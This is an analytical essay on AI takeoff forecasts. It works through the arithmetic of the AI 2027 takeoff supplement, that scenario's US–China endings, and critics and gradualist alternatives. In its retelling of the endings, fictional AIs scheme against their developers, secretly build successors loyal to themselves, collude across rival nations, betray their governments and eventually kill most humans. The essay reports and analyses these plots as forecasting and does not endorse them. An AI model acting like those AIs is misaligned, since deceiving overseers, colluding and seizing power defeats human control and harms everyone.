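| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The first row fits better once the formula allows for the 15% chance that there is no gap, which lowers the result from 0.40 to 0.34. Kokotajlo and Lifland describe the multiplier as rising over time. If it rose by a fixed percentage each calendar month, the second gap would take only 0.19 years. Their published medians instead fit a multiplier that rises with the work done.

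The published medians for the three gaps between the superhuman coder and superintelligence add up to about nine months, but the median date for superintelligence is thirteen months after the superhuman coder. The median for the whole period is longer than the sum of the medians because each gap can be at most a few months shorter than its median but could be decades longer.

Under this formula, the forecast also depends much more on the speedup a superhuman coder could give an ordinary research team than on whether superintelligence would really speed up research 2,000-fold. Halving the first multiplier from 5 to 2.5 would add nearly three months to takeoff, while halving the final one from 2,000 to 1,000 would add only two or three weeks. In the second gap, the first half of the work takes about three-quarters of the calendar time, because the AI is still relatively slow.

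### No new chips

In this model, OpenBrain's compute for training and experiments does not grow. Kokotajlo and Lifland focus on software because researchers can use a better algorithm almost immediately, while a better chip design takes a long time to reach mass production.

This simplification distorts the forecast if takeoff lasts much longer than a year. A real company would keep buying chips during a ten-year takeoff, and those chips would help it keep progressing after software improvements alone had stalled. The forecast's very late dates for superintelligence are therefore probably too late. They make more sense as a measure of how likely software-only acceleration is to run out.

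### How uncertain the year is

The supplement's 80% interval for superintelligence runs from June 2027, three months after the superhuman coder, to beyond 2100, more than 70 years after it. That is far wider than *AI 2027*'s range of five times faster or slower. The interval implies at least a 10% chance that better software alone would not produce superintelligence this century.

The simulation behind this interval varies the human-only years but treats the multipliers as exact, which Kokotajlo and Lifland list among its limitations. Their 90% interval for the superhuman AI researcher's multiplier, using the method in the table of steps, is 8 to 139. If the next multiplier were still ten times larger, the second gap would take eleven months at 8 and less than three weeks at 139, instead of three and a half months.

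AI 2027 also assumes unusually good returns to research, measured by r, the number of times the AI's research output doubles for each doubling of all the research done so far. Going from 10 to 15 years of research is about 0.6 of a doubling. AI 2027 expects output to grow about fivefold over that step, or 2.3 doublings, so r is about 4. Tom Davidson, whose 2023 takeoff model has a similar formula, estimated r at 2 in 2022 and later at 1.2.

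Davidson mainly measures how much less compute newer algorithms need to match older AI. Kokotajlo and Lifland think this misses a lot, because newer algorithms can also do things that older ones might not manage with any amount of compute. That is a reasonable point, but it is hard to measure, and the forecast depends on it heavily. They work through a case where r is about 2.3, in which the second gap takes 60 human-only years. That comes to eleven months on the calendar. Putting Davidson's 1.2 into the same formula gives about 520 human-only years, or eight years on the calendar. (Davidson himself expected something faster. He gave a 50% chance that full automation of AI research would squeeze three years of progress into one.)

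Four professional forecasters from FutureSearch contributed outside estimates to the supplement. For the first gap, their combined median was 0.55 years, a little under twice the published 0.3. For the second, three of them estimated that the work would take 11.5 years with humans alone, compared with Kokotajlo and Lifland's 19, but a full calendar year with AI help. These estimates imply an average speed-up of roughly 12, compared with 64 in the calculation above. The three seem to have thought that the problem was easier but that AI would help much less.

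*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, an essay that otherwise praises the model as thorough and candid, objects that the model's guesses mostly build on one another. Errors can partly cancel out when several methods estimate the same quantity, but a result that depends on a chain of guesses deserves less confidence than any single guess in the chain. This applies most to the human-only years, because the 95 years depend on the 19, which depend on the 5. The 25x has two partly separate estimates behind it.

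The forecast is therefore good evidence that a takeoff of about a year is consistent with a fairly careful set of assumptions, but much weaker evidence that takeoff will last one year rather than ten.

### The multipliers in the story

*AI 2027* follows these numbers closely but not exactly. AI triples the pace of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress in January 2027, and the superhuman coder raises this multiplier to 4 in March, compared with 5 in the supplement. The multiplier then reaches 10 in June, 25 in August and 50 in September. The formula gives a similar pace, taking three months to go from 5 to 10 and two months from 25 to 50.

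The story reaches superintelligence in December 2027, four months before the model's median. Kokotajlo and Lifland kept adjusting their forecasts after fixing the order of events, and they consider the story's dates nearly as plausible as their medians. Lifland told AXRP that making takeoff twice as fast or twice as slow would have meant rewriting much of the scenario. The group used the takeoff forecast partly to space out the milestones, but mostly to explain reasoning they already had.

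In the story, unlike in the model, OpenBrain's compute keeps growing. It grows only at its normal rate, because the multipliers apply only to algorithmic progress. A multiplier of 4 therefore only about doubles the overall rate of progress, according to a note in *AI 2027*. By September, with the multiplier at 50, OpenBrain makes about a year of ordinary algorithmic progress every week.

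## AI 2027's two endings: what the takeoff does to the US–China balance

By September 2027 in *AI 2027*, China's DeepCent is only two months behind OpenBrain, but AI has sped up OpenBrain's research 50-fold. If a lead is worth its length times the research speed-up, the United States should soon be able to dictate terms to China. In both endings, however, the two sides' AIs negotiate an end to the arms race, and the countries don't go to war. In one ending, the Chinese government still falls around 2030 in a bloodless coup planned by the AIs, which is an American victory by most definitions.

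### How China stays close

In mid-2026 DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain. China has 12% of the world's AI compute, a mixture of smuggled chips, older chips and domestic ones about three years behind the best. The government begins to nationalise AI research. Over the next year it brings the best researchers together under DeepCent and sends most new chips to a giant data centre at the Tianwan nuclear power plant. China still falls behind on algorithms, because OpenBrain has better AI to help with research.

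Chinese intelligence believes it can steal one of OpenBrain's models, but perhaps only once, since OpenBrain would notice and tighten its security. So it waits for Agent-2, which triples the pace of OpenBrain's algorithmic research, and steals it in February 2027. Using an insider's credentials, the thieves copy the 2.5-terabyte file of the model's weights in 25 pieces from 25 servers in under two hours. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough chips can run the model.

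The President retaliates with cyberattacks to sabotage DeepCent. These do no serious immediate damage, because China has by then concentrated 40% of its AI compute at Tianwan and cut the site off from outside networks. Both countries move forces around Taiwan.

In AI 2027, DeepCent stays behind OpenBrain even with the stolen model, mainly because it has fewer chips. By August 2027 China has 10% of the world's AI compute, while American companies together have 70%, including OpenBrain's 20%. AI makes algorithmic progress 10 times as fast at DeepCent and 25 times as fast at OpenBrain. A last spy sends Beijing the design of Agent-3 and the plans for Agent-4 before American wiretaps expose the leak. From then on DeepCent has to train its own models.

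| Date in the story | OpenBrain's multiplier | DeepCent's multiplier | DeepCent's lag | Share of world AI compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | – | – | 6 months | China 12% |
| August 2027 | 25 | 10 | 2 months | OpenBrain 20%, China 10% |
| November 2027, race ending | 250 | – | 3 months | – |
| December 2027, slowdown ending | similar to DeepCent's | similar to OpenBrain's | none | OpenBrain 50%, China 10% |
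| February 2028, slowdown ending | 200 | 150 | small | OpenBrain 50%, China 10% |

### What two months are worth

Two months at 25 times the human pace is 50 months, or about four years, of algorithmic progress. That overstates OpenBrain's lead in August, because its multiplier was only 10 in June. If the multiplier rose by a steady percentage from 10 to 25, OpenBrain made about 33 months of progress, or 2.7 years. DeepCent's multiplier in August is the same as OpenBrain's in June, so the story's figures are consistent with a two-month lead.

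OpenBrain's lead also tends to grow because its multiplier is higher than DeepCent's. If DeepCent's multiplier stayed at 10, it would need more than three months to make the progress that OpenBrain made in two. In the race ending, DeepCent is three months behind by November.

The multiplier applies only to algorithms, so even the full four years equal just a little over two years of overall AI progress.

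The lead gives almost no advantage in weapons at this point. The Pentagon has had a contract with OpenBrain since late 2026, but bureaucracy and procurement rules slow its use of the technology. Nobody has yet connected the latest models to military command networks. New kinds of weapons don't appear in the story until 2028.

Hacking is the exception. Agent-2 is only slightly worse than the best human hackers, and OpenBrain can run thousands of copies at once. No cyberattack in the story comes close to leaving an opponent blind and defenceless, though in August American defence officials wonder whether a six-month lead in AI could do so. The first wave of attacks fails, and later attacks in the slowdown ending slow DeepCent by 25% and then 40% without stopping it.

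### Plans for war and no treaty

In August 2027, both governments prepare for their rivalry to escalate. Washington tightens export controls on chips and draws up a plan to take over other American companies' data centres for OpenBrain. The Pentagon plans physical attacks on Chinese data centres. American diplomats consider an arms control treaty, but their government would rather extend its lead.

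In Beijing, the doves want to try harder to steal the next model, perhaps by getting people inside a data centre. The hawks want to act against Taiwan, where the chipmaker TSMC produces more than 80% of American AI chips. China also approaches the Americans about a treaty, without success.

*AI 2027* doesn't explain why the hawks lose the argument over Taiwan, but its timetable suggests a reason. A blockade would cut off new chips, but OpenBrain would still have the ones it already uses. With superintelligence only four months away, China would be risking a war to stop deliveries that hardly matter. A blockade would do the Americans far more harm if the takeoff lasted five years.

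### If the Americans race on

In September 2027, researchers at OpenBrain find signs that Agent-4 is working against them. Their warning leaks to the press in October, and a committee of company and government representatives votes on whether to keep using the model. The vote is 6–4 in favor in one ending and 6–4 against in the other.

In the race ending, OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4, which secretly designs its successor, Agent-5, to protect Agent-4's interests instead of OpenBrain's. In November, China's General Secretary offers unprecedented concessions in return for a pause. He understands that the United States could soon use AI to bring down his government, and he fears that the AIs are out of control. The US President refuses because America is winning.

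On paper, the United States is far ahead. With AI multiplying the pace of research by 250, a three-month lead equals more than 60 years of human-pace research, although diminishing returns would reduce that. Yet China remains a serious military rival throughout 2028. Agent-5 warns American commanders that China is building new drones, hypersonic missiles and the means for an AI-assisted nuclear first strike, and it promises weapons that can counter them. Chinese AIs make the same case in Beijing. Both countries set up special economic zones where AI-run factories, exempt from the usual regulations, produce robots and weapons on an enormous scale.

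Agent-5's proposals include a few thousand undersea drones that would follow enemy missile submarines and attack them all at once, and small explosive drones that spies could launch from a few kilometres outside a base or data centre. By 2029 both sides have insect-sized drones that can poison soldiers. Both have better missile interceptors, but also missiles that are harder to intercept.

Then the two countries agree to end their arms race and replace both AIs with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, which is supposed to help both nations flourish. But it serves the two AIs that designed it, which have been cooperating against the humans since 2028, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone.

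In AI 2027, the American AI uses the fear of China to get factories, weapons and a say in military decisions, and a quick American victory would have removed its best argument for them. The AI never tries to win for the United States, so the scenario doesn't show whether a three-month lead would be enough to win a real contest.

### If they slow down

In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4 and builds Safer-1, a model whose reasoning people can read. Safer-1 makes research 20 times faster, compared with 70 times for Agent-4. By December 2027, the American lead is gone. Aschenbrenner had warned that neither side could risk slowing down with a lead of only two months.

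The Americans recover by pooling their compute. In November the President uses the Defense Production Act, which gives the government powers over private industry, to shut down the AGI projects of five trailing American companies and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. The companies' leaders cooperate in return for a place in the merged project. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute rises from 20% to 50%, five times China's. China can no longer make up for a shortage of chips with better ideas from brilliant researchers, because AIs now do all the research on both sides.

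China asks for a mutual slowdown and considers going to war if it can't get one. Diplomats discuss a pause, a joint research project and an international inspectorate, and agree on none of them, mainly because neither government wants to be seen giving in or believes that technical checks would stop the other from cheating.

By February 2028 OpenBrain has five times DeepCent's compute, but its multiplier is only a third higher, at 200 compared with 150. American cyberattacks and China's precautions against them slow DeepCent by 40%. If DeepCent's multiplier doesn't already include that slowdown, DeepCent is working at less than half OpenBrain's pace.

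OpenBrain's AI sets out three options for the President:

- The United States could hold back, and China would overtake it.
- It could race until it was able to crush China militarily or bring down its government from within, but China might see this coming and start a war, possibly a nuclear one.
- It could make a deal that gave each side most of what it wanted.

The President chooses to race. He thinks China may not fight, and that if it does, the two sides can probably reach a deal before the war turns nuclear. Both countries start building robot armies.

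OpenBrain reaches superintelligence in April with Safer-4, which does what its American masters want. The Chinese AI, DeepCent-2, has no loyalty to China. In July 2028 it secretly contacts Safer-4 and offers to betray China. The two AIs agree to divide the resources of outer space, with the larger share going to the American side because it is stronger. In exchange for a few percent more of those resources, DeepCent-2 would let the United States replace the Chinese government. Beijing sees only a decoy peace treaty that seems to give both countries almost everything they want. Safer-4 tells the White House about the whole arrangement.

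To enforce the treaty, both countries gradually replace their chips with new ones that can run only a jointly designed AI, which follows the treaty over any later order. According to an appendix, backing out would be hard because if one side broke the deal when 30% of its chips had been replaced, it would have to fight that 30% of its own infrastructure as well as all of its enemy's.

Around 2030, pro-democracy protests spread through China, and the government's attempts to suppress them are sabotaged by its own AI. A drone-assisted coup follows, and then elections. Other countries join a world government that is called the United Nations but is plainly under American control. The AI Futures Project's short summary of this ending mentions the favourable deal but leaves out the coup, so its readers could easily take the outcome for a compromise.

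In this ending, the United States achieves its aims without using its new weapons. Its strength determines how the AIs divide the gains, but the Chinese government falls because its own AI betrays it.

### What keeps the two countries from fighting

The AI Futures Project expects a race to superintelligence to end in war, a deal or "effective surrender". By default, the leading country gains a decisive advantage. Its rivals expect this and press for an agreement, and they may prefer to fight if they can't get one. Both of AI 2027's endings result in a deal, an outcome that depends mostly on four assumptions.

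**Theft keeps China close.** If China had not stolen Agent-2, DeepCent would probably be much more than two months behind in August 2027. The officials who want to race would lose their best argument, which is that any pause would hand China the lead. If they raced anyway, China would face a wider gap and have more reason to attack early. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain could spend a few months on safety and stay ahead without taking over its competitors' chips.

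The scenario allows only those few months for making AI safe. Eli Lifland told AXRP that the group spent some time trying to write a good ending in which this took longer, but couldn't find geopolitical assumptions that seemed realistic. That counts against any plan that relies on a long American pause while China is close behind.

**Compute sets the pace.** If ideas mattered more than chips, DeepCent could overtake OpenBrain after the theft, and the Americans could not use compute to regain their lead after slowing down. The July 2028 bargain would favour China, or the two sides would be equal and might not agree. Lifland suggests that a leader in a fast takeoff could also gain compute without the government's help, because the company with the better AI gets more out of every chip and can afford to outbid the others.

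**Each side fears nuclear war.** This restrains the Americans less than one might expect, since the President in the slowdown ending knowingly takes the risk. In the race ending it also restrains Agent-5, which moves slowly partly because humans still have nuclear weapons and could use them to set it back a long way. If either government believed that it could disarm the other, or that the other would soon be able to disarm it, it would find the plans for strikes on data centres much more attractive. Either ending could then turn into a war before the AIs could negotiate.

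**The AIs prefer to bargain.** This matters most because the human negotiators fail in August 2027 and again in both endings. If both AIs in the race ending were loyal to their governments, two heavily armed countries would face each other in 2029, with the stronger one's AI trying to win. The countries might still make a deal, but nothing in the story suggests that their leaders could have reached one without AI help.

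If DeepCent-2 had been loyal in the slowdown ending, it would have negotiated for China. Beijing might have got a real treaty from a weaker position, or refused one and fought, but it would not have lost power to a coup that its own AI helped to organise. Asked about a world with several misaligned AIs, Lifland said they could probably cooperate, but that it depends on how similar their goals are.

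Another reason, unrelated to geopolitics, is that a writer who picks the most likely event each month will leave out everything that is unlikely in any particular month. Lifland gives the example of a dramatic event with a 3% chance of happening each month. It has about a 50% chance of happening within two years, but a story written this way would never include it. He thinks the group should probably have included more shocks.

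The group's reply to critics of *AI 2027* makes a similar point about an alternative scenario by the writer Yitzi, in which a conflict over Taiwan, a stock market crash and public protests delay the takeoff. If each event had an independent 30% chance, a story made up of likely events would include none of them, even though the chance of at least one would be about 66%. The absence of a war from both endings is therefore weak evidence that the group thinks war is unlikely.

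### What critics say about the governments

Inference Magazine's review of *AI 2027* accepts that AI will progress quickly but finds the scenario's portrayal of governments unrealistic. In the race ending, the committee is jubilant at the chance to beat China, and in the slowdown ending, the President chooses outright victory. The review argues that great powers don't treat the nuclear balance this way. Even the appearance of a decisive advantage is dangerous, because the other side may act on it, so both governments would want to check each other's capabilities and have their own checked.

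That fairly describes how nuclear powers have an interest in behaving, but it doesn't show that they would manage it in a few months. The review also mixes up the two endings, which makes the American leaders look more careless than they are in either. In the slowdown ending, the President is told explicitly about the nuclear risk before he decides. In the race ending, the General Secretary asks for a treaty, as the review recommends.

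The review's complaint that other countries appear as "background extras" is harder to answer. In AI 2027, European leaders hold summits and demand a pause, joined by India, Israel, Russia and China, but this has no effect. Britain's AI safety institute doesn't learn about the most important models, because its agreement with OpenBrain covers only models released outside the company. Russia tries and fails to steal Agent-2, and later hints at "strategic countermeasures".

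AI 2027 gives Russia little to do, which is a serious omission in a forecast about the military balance because Russia has thousands of nuclear weapons. If American interceptors and submarine-hunting drones threatened China's deterrent, they would threaten Russia's too. Taiwan does just as little, although it makes most of the chips the race depends on.

The reviewer's explanation is that AI stays too secret in the story. Companies need income to pay for research, so the reviewer expects them to sell their best models, which would let other governments see what is coming. The group replied to a similar argument from the policy writer Anton Leicht that a takeoff lasts only about a year, and that private demonstrations would keep investors funding the companies for that long. So this disagreement is partly about takeoff speed. In a slower takeoff, allies would have much more time to learn what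 is happening and use what influence they have.

Other critics doubt that China would be behind. Max Harms praises the scenario overall in *Thoughts on AI 2027* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025), but doesn't think China will clearly fall behind or need to "wake up" to the race. The host of the YouTube channel AI Explained thinks *AI 2027* underestimates the chance that China would match or overtake the United States.

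The group stood by its prediction and said it was preparing a fuller defence. It responded briefly to Harms in the reply to critics of *AI 2027*, but its argument was about American companies. It said that most industries have a leader, and that in a fast takeoff even a small lead in time becomes a big gap in capability. That explains why a lead would matter, but not why an American company would hold it. If China were level with the US in August 2027, OpenBrain's slowdown would put DeepCent ahead, and the US would be the side asking for a treaty.

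Harms also objects to the idea that one American company would be months ahead of the rest, because rivals keep catching up as staff change jobs, people talk at parties and companies publish results. In a comment on *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a member of the group agreed that the race had turned out closer than the story suggests, though he still thought one company could plausibly lead by a couple of months in a few years. Lifland said on AXRP that the group had chosen a single leader because OpenAI seemed to be ahead when they began writing in early 2024, and that he now thinks a close race is more likely.

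This makes the slowdown ending harder to believe. In the story, one committee can slow down the leading American project. If three or four companies were level, each would worry about the others as well as China, and the government would have to restrain them all at once. China would also have several companies to steal from, and poor security at any one of them would be enough.

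## Scenarios and essays that assume a slower takeoff, and the balance they expect

In *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness*, AI goes from automating research to superintelligence in about a year. Other writers expect laboratories, factories and institutions to slow this down, and some think it will take decades. Those who expect a slower takeoff don't always expect a more even military balance. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expects the physical world to hold AI back for years, but still wants the United States and its allies to use AI to gain military superiority.

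### Decades of progress in five to ten years

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) is mainly about the good that AI could do. He asks what "powerful AI", a term he prefers to AGI, could achieve in the first five to ten years after it arrives. He defines it as a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can work alone for days or weeks on anything a person could do remotely. Millions of copies would run at 10 to 100 times human speed, forming what he calls "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

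Amodei rejects both the idea that such an AI would transform the world within days and the idea that it would add little. Borrowing from economics, he argues that extra intelligence helps only until something else runs short, just as an air force short of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. Cells grow at their own speed, physicists have no accelerator big enough to choose between their many theories, and laws and habits change slowly. He expects AI to find ways around many of these limits in time, for example by inventing laboratory methods that replace animal experiments.

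Amodei makes this argument in most detail for biology. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of the field's progress. The same few people often make these discoveries, and many come years later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool for editing genes. Amodei concludes that a shortage of talent limits discovery, and that much more talent could raise the rate at least tenfold. Overall, he predicts that biology and medicine will make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years.

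That is the same tenfold pace that Aschenbrenner assumes for technology in general, although Amodei is more cautious about how fast AI improves itself. He doesn't apply the figure to weapons, and there is no obvious way to convert it. Weapons don't need clinical trials, but engineers still have to build and test prototypes.

Amodei bases his military conclusion on a political argument instead. He thinks AI will help propaganda and surveillance at least as much as it helps democracy, so he wants democracies to be ahead when powerful AI arrives. Under his "entente strategy", a coalition of democracies would secure its chip supply, build AI quickly and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. It would use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and offer a share of the benefits to countries that supported it. Isolated adversaries would eventually do better by accepting the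 same offer than by fighting a stronger opponent. He hopes for an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the democracies' dominance at the end of the Cold War.

A slow takeoff is a problem for this plan because denying chips to China works only while China can't make enough good ones, and a decade would give it time to learn. Amodei addressed this in his next major essay, writing that China was several years behind in producing advanced chips in quantity and that the critical period would very likely fall within those years. The strategy therefore depends on powerful AI arriving soon, even if its effects take longer.

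### What Amodei changed in 2026

Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) gave much more weight to AI that improves AI. At the time, AI was already doing 90% of the programming for Anthropic's products, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Amodei thought one generation of AI might be able to build the next on its own within one or two years, and the leader could then keep extending its lead.

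He also argued that rivals would need comparably powerful AI to develop good countermeasures, such as drones to fight drones, so the military balance would depend on the balance in AI. If one country's armed forces controlled the geniuses and nobody else had an equivalent, a war would resemble one between humans and mice. He wasn't sure that nuclear weapons would protect the weaker side and thought the stakes were too high to rely on them.

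In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei compared a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. Taken literally, the comparison makes a three-year lead worth more than 400 years of military technology, which implies research at roughly 150 times the human pace. At the tenfold pace of his 2024 essay, the same lead would be worth thirty years. The comparison is only an image, but he offers no estimate in its place. He imagines dividing up 100 million geniuses, with ten million assigned to weapons research, ten million to drone manufacture, and the rest to other work. Those numbers describe how much thinking a country could apply to a problem, but the results might not grow in proportion, as his own example of the pilots and planes illustrates.

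Much of the argument in Anthropic's two scenarios for the United States and China in 2028, published in May 2026, depends on the compute lead. The company says that the democracies are in a strong position and that their main task is not to squander it. In the bad scenario, China's authoritarian government wins with the help of American compute.

By September, Amodei wanted the industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he reported that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation. He thought that even an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger if developers used the time to make them safer. He proposed that companies first admit outside evaluators, that democratic countries then coordinate their pace, and that these countries finally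 try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposed legal speed limits to prevent AI from taking over its own development completely. He still rejected a pause because he didn't want authoritarian states to build the technology first.

These proposals resemble Aschenbrenner's idea of spending part of a healthy lead on safety. They also ask China to cooperate while denying it the chips it would need to catch up, and a government that expects to end up permanently weaker has little reason to help its rival develop powerful AI safely. In the September essay, Amodei urged Washington to block sales of powerful AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to crack down on smuggling and remote access to foreign data centres. Beijing's response was hostile, as Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan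 a Cold War script*.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks how a marginal advantage in one frontier model would become military domination, and why manufacturing, energy, engineers, alliances and logistics count for so little in the argument. He adds that if AI does become powerful enough to make them irrelevant, nobody should assume that the United States would still control it.

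### Games in which the players choose

Intelligence Rising is a tabletop game in which teams play the American and Chinese governments and companies such as Microsoft and Baidu, competing to build "radically transformative AI". Unlike a written scenario, in which a single author decides how both sides behave, the game has different people make those decisions and deal with the other team's response. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024.

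Teams often reached radically transformative AI at the same time, so there were several winners. Companies usually sided with their own country's government. When one bloc fell behind, it often used military force to stop the leader from deploying its AI. Players sometimes used force earlier too, mostly over Taiwan, but this rarely decided the game. Losing access to chips slowed AI development but didn't stop it. Theft of AI models or algorithms was one of the most common events across the games.

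This supports some of *AI 2027*'s plot, especially the theft and the failure of human diplomacy, but suggests more fighting. Players could reach agreements to slow down, usually after governments stepped in, but trust was hard to establish and deception was common. Over the years, the facilitators became much more worried about a direct war over AI and more willing to accept China "winning" the race, especially if an agreement guaranteed the independence of Western states.

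The evidence is what the three lead facilitators told an interviewer about the games. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe outcomes with words like "often" and "typically", so we can't tell how many of the 43 games ended in war. The games took almost 200 hours in total, or about four and a half hours each, and players may take risks in an afternoon that no president would take. The game also can't test takeoff speed, because its designers decided what AI could do and what it would cost to develop. The recurring attacks by the losing side are still informative, because different groups of people with no real hostility towards each other kept concluding that they couldn't risk letting the leader finish.

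Before writing *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project ran exercises that assumed a fast takeoff and had someone play the AIs. The exercises helped the group find moves it had overlooked, but they are not independent support for the scenario because the same people designed the exercises and wrote the story.

RAND ran a series of exercises called "The Day After AGI", in which participants recommended how the US government should respond. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) found that their advice depended on how much time they thought they had, which in turn depended on what they took AGI to be. Participants who believed that the first country to get AGI would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would have bypassed the government's normal procedures. Belief in a fast takeoff can therefore change policy even if the belief is wrong.

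### Scenario sets that vary the pace

*How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, a 2025 RAND report by Pavel, Ke and colleagues, presents eight scenarios that differ partly in how many actors develop AGI. RAND's summary describes "The New '90s", in which centralised development strengthens the United States while others trail behind, and "Cold War 2", in which decentralised development helps its rivals, especially China. In "The Corked Bottle", a large-scale AI malfunction leads the world to halt development. A slow takeoff makes the decentralised scenarios more likely, because developers a few months behind remain competitive.

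*Advanced AI Possible Futures*, by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), has five scenarios with two endings each. The scenarios differ in how fast AI advances and in whether one actor dominates or several compete. In the fast scenarios, AI automates AI research and capabilities grow rapidly, while in the gradual ones, progress levels off and developers turn to narrower systems for particular uses.

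CFG's method shows how much a set of scenarios depends on what its authors rule out. The team started with 25 factors and kept nine, including whether AI makes the whole AI research process at least three times faster and whether the United States leads China by less than a year. They treated each of the nine as a yes or no, which gives 512 combinations, and discarded those that seemed implausible or irrelevant.

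One pairing CFG discarded was an all-out US–China arms race without automated AI research, which is the slow arms race a gradualist would most want to examine. The team reasoned that AI probably wouldn't become a big enough security priority without very rapid gains. It defined an arms race as government projects worth more than $10 billion on each side, aimed at a decisive advantage. That is a high bar, but a milder rivalry clearly doesn't need automated research. The United States began restricting advanced chip exports to China in 2022, and Amodei called for military superiority in an essay that didn't depend on an intelligence explosion.

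CFG also left decisive advantage off the list of nine because the team saw it as a consequence of other factors. They defined it as AI that can undermine nuclear deterrence, and thought superintelligence would probably lead to it. So the scenarios vary the speed of AI progress but mostly assume that superintelligence leads to military dominance.

### The case for decades

The best-known gradualist essay is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. By "normal" they mean that AI is like electricity and the internet, which transformed the economy over decades and under human control. They treat inventing new AI methods, developing useful products and changing how people and organisations work as separate processes, the last of which is slow. A breakthrough can speed up invention without making people and organisations adapt much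 faster.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is electricity. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came about forty years after the first power stations, once owners had rearranged whole factories around many small motors and retrained their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread even more slowly where mistakes can kill people, because users there need it to be reliable as well as capable.

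The essay explicitly leaves out military AI, since much of it is secret and competition between armed forces works differently. Citing the essay against *AI 2027*'s military outcome therefore extends its argument. This is reasonable for equipment such as ships and sensors, which crews have to learn to use, but weaker in wartime, when armed forces accept failures that a hospital wouldn't.

Ege Erdil, then at the research group Epoch AI, argued for a long timeline on different grounds in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025). He expected AI to be able to do all remote work in about 2045, partly because AI companies' revenue, though growing very fast, was still tiny compared with the wages it would have to replace. He also doubted that software could advance rapidly without more compute, since researchers need compute as well as ideas. And he thought that skills such as carrying out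 long projects would take much more compute than solving hard puzzles.

Erdil still expects the economy to grow explosively once AI can replace most workers. He thinks this growth would come from billions of AI workers and the chips, power stations and factories they need, and that rivals could see it coming. A country's total capacity to build would therefore matter more than a few months' lead in one laboratory. That would help China, which has large manufacturing and energy industries, if it could also get enough chips.

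### Why spreading a technology might matter more than inventing it

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding makes the historical case in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that a country's rise depends on how widely it spreads a general-purpose technology, one with uses throughout the economy. A common alternative theory is that a country rises by dominating the most important new industries.

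Before the First World War, for example, Germany led in chemicals, especially synthetic dyes, but the United States pulled ahead economically because its many mechanical engineers spread machine tools and standardised parts from one industry to another. In the 1980s Japan took the lead in several electronics industries, and many people expected it to overtake the United States. Ding thinks it didn't partly because Americans made better use of computers across the rest of the economy.

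Ding and Allan Dafoe applied this to war in *Engines of Power* (2023). They argue that a general-purpose technology changes armed forces broadly but late, and often indirectly. Electricity gave armies better communications and searchlights. It also ran the factories that made their equipment, and smelters needed enormous amounts of it to produce aluminium for aircraft. Armies needed an economy with many electricians, power stations and electrified factories to get those benefits, and couldn't get them just by buying an electrical invention.

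This is why the process takes decades, and why different strengths matter than in *AI 2027*. If one country invents a technology a year before its rival but takes fifteen years to spread it, while the rival takes twelve, the rival finishes two years ahead. Technical education, civilian industry and the ability to reorganise would then matter more than the best laboratory. Military planners have started to worry about this too. *AI National Security Scenarios*, the report of a 2025 Canadian workshop, lists relative military decline through slow or inadequate adoption among the main risks.

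Ding has argued that China is much better at producing new technology than at spreading it, which would favour the United States. But if Chinese factories adopted AI faster than American ones, China would have the advantage by the same reasoning.

Nuclear weapons are the obvious exception to this history. Scientists discovered fission in 1938, and the United States used an atomic bomb in 1945, long before nuclear power had changed the economy. Dafoe and Ding distinguish general-purpose technologies from narrower inventions like the bomb. AI might affect war mainly as electricity did, or it might produce something like the bomb. The fast-takeoff scenarios require only one or two such inventions, such as a way to find every missile submarine.

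### The replies, and what 2026 adds

Scott Alexander replied to Narayanan and Kapoor for the AI Futures Project in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). He pointed out that doctors, lawyers and programmers were already using chatbots at work without waiting for their employers to reorganise. Factories had to be redesigned before they could make good use of electric motors, but a sufficiently capable AI could help with the redesign.

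A second reply to the gradualists follows from the plot of *AI 2027*, in which takeoff happens inside one company that only has to adopt its own AI. Slow adoption by hospitals or shipyards wouldn't delay superintelligence, but it could still delay the military result. The gradualists' historical evidence is therefore a stronger objection to the step from superintelligence to military advantage than to the takeoff itself.

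In late 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a statement of common ground with members of the AI Futures Project. Both sides agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until strong AGI existed, and that strong AGI wouldn't be a normal technology if companies developed and deployed it soon. They therefore disagree mainly about whether strong AGI will arrive in the next few years. If it does, Narayanan and Kapoor's account of electricity is a much weaker guide to what would follow.

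AI research sped up in 2026, which counts against forecasts that it would stay at its old pace. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei attributes the faster progress mainly to AI's growing ability to build its successors. He has a commercial interest in how people see his products, but he was arguing for limits on his own company. Erdil's date of 2045 looks considerably less likely than it did in early 2025.

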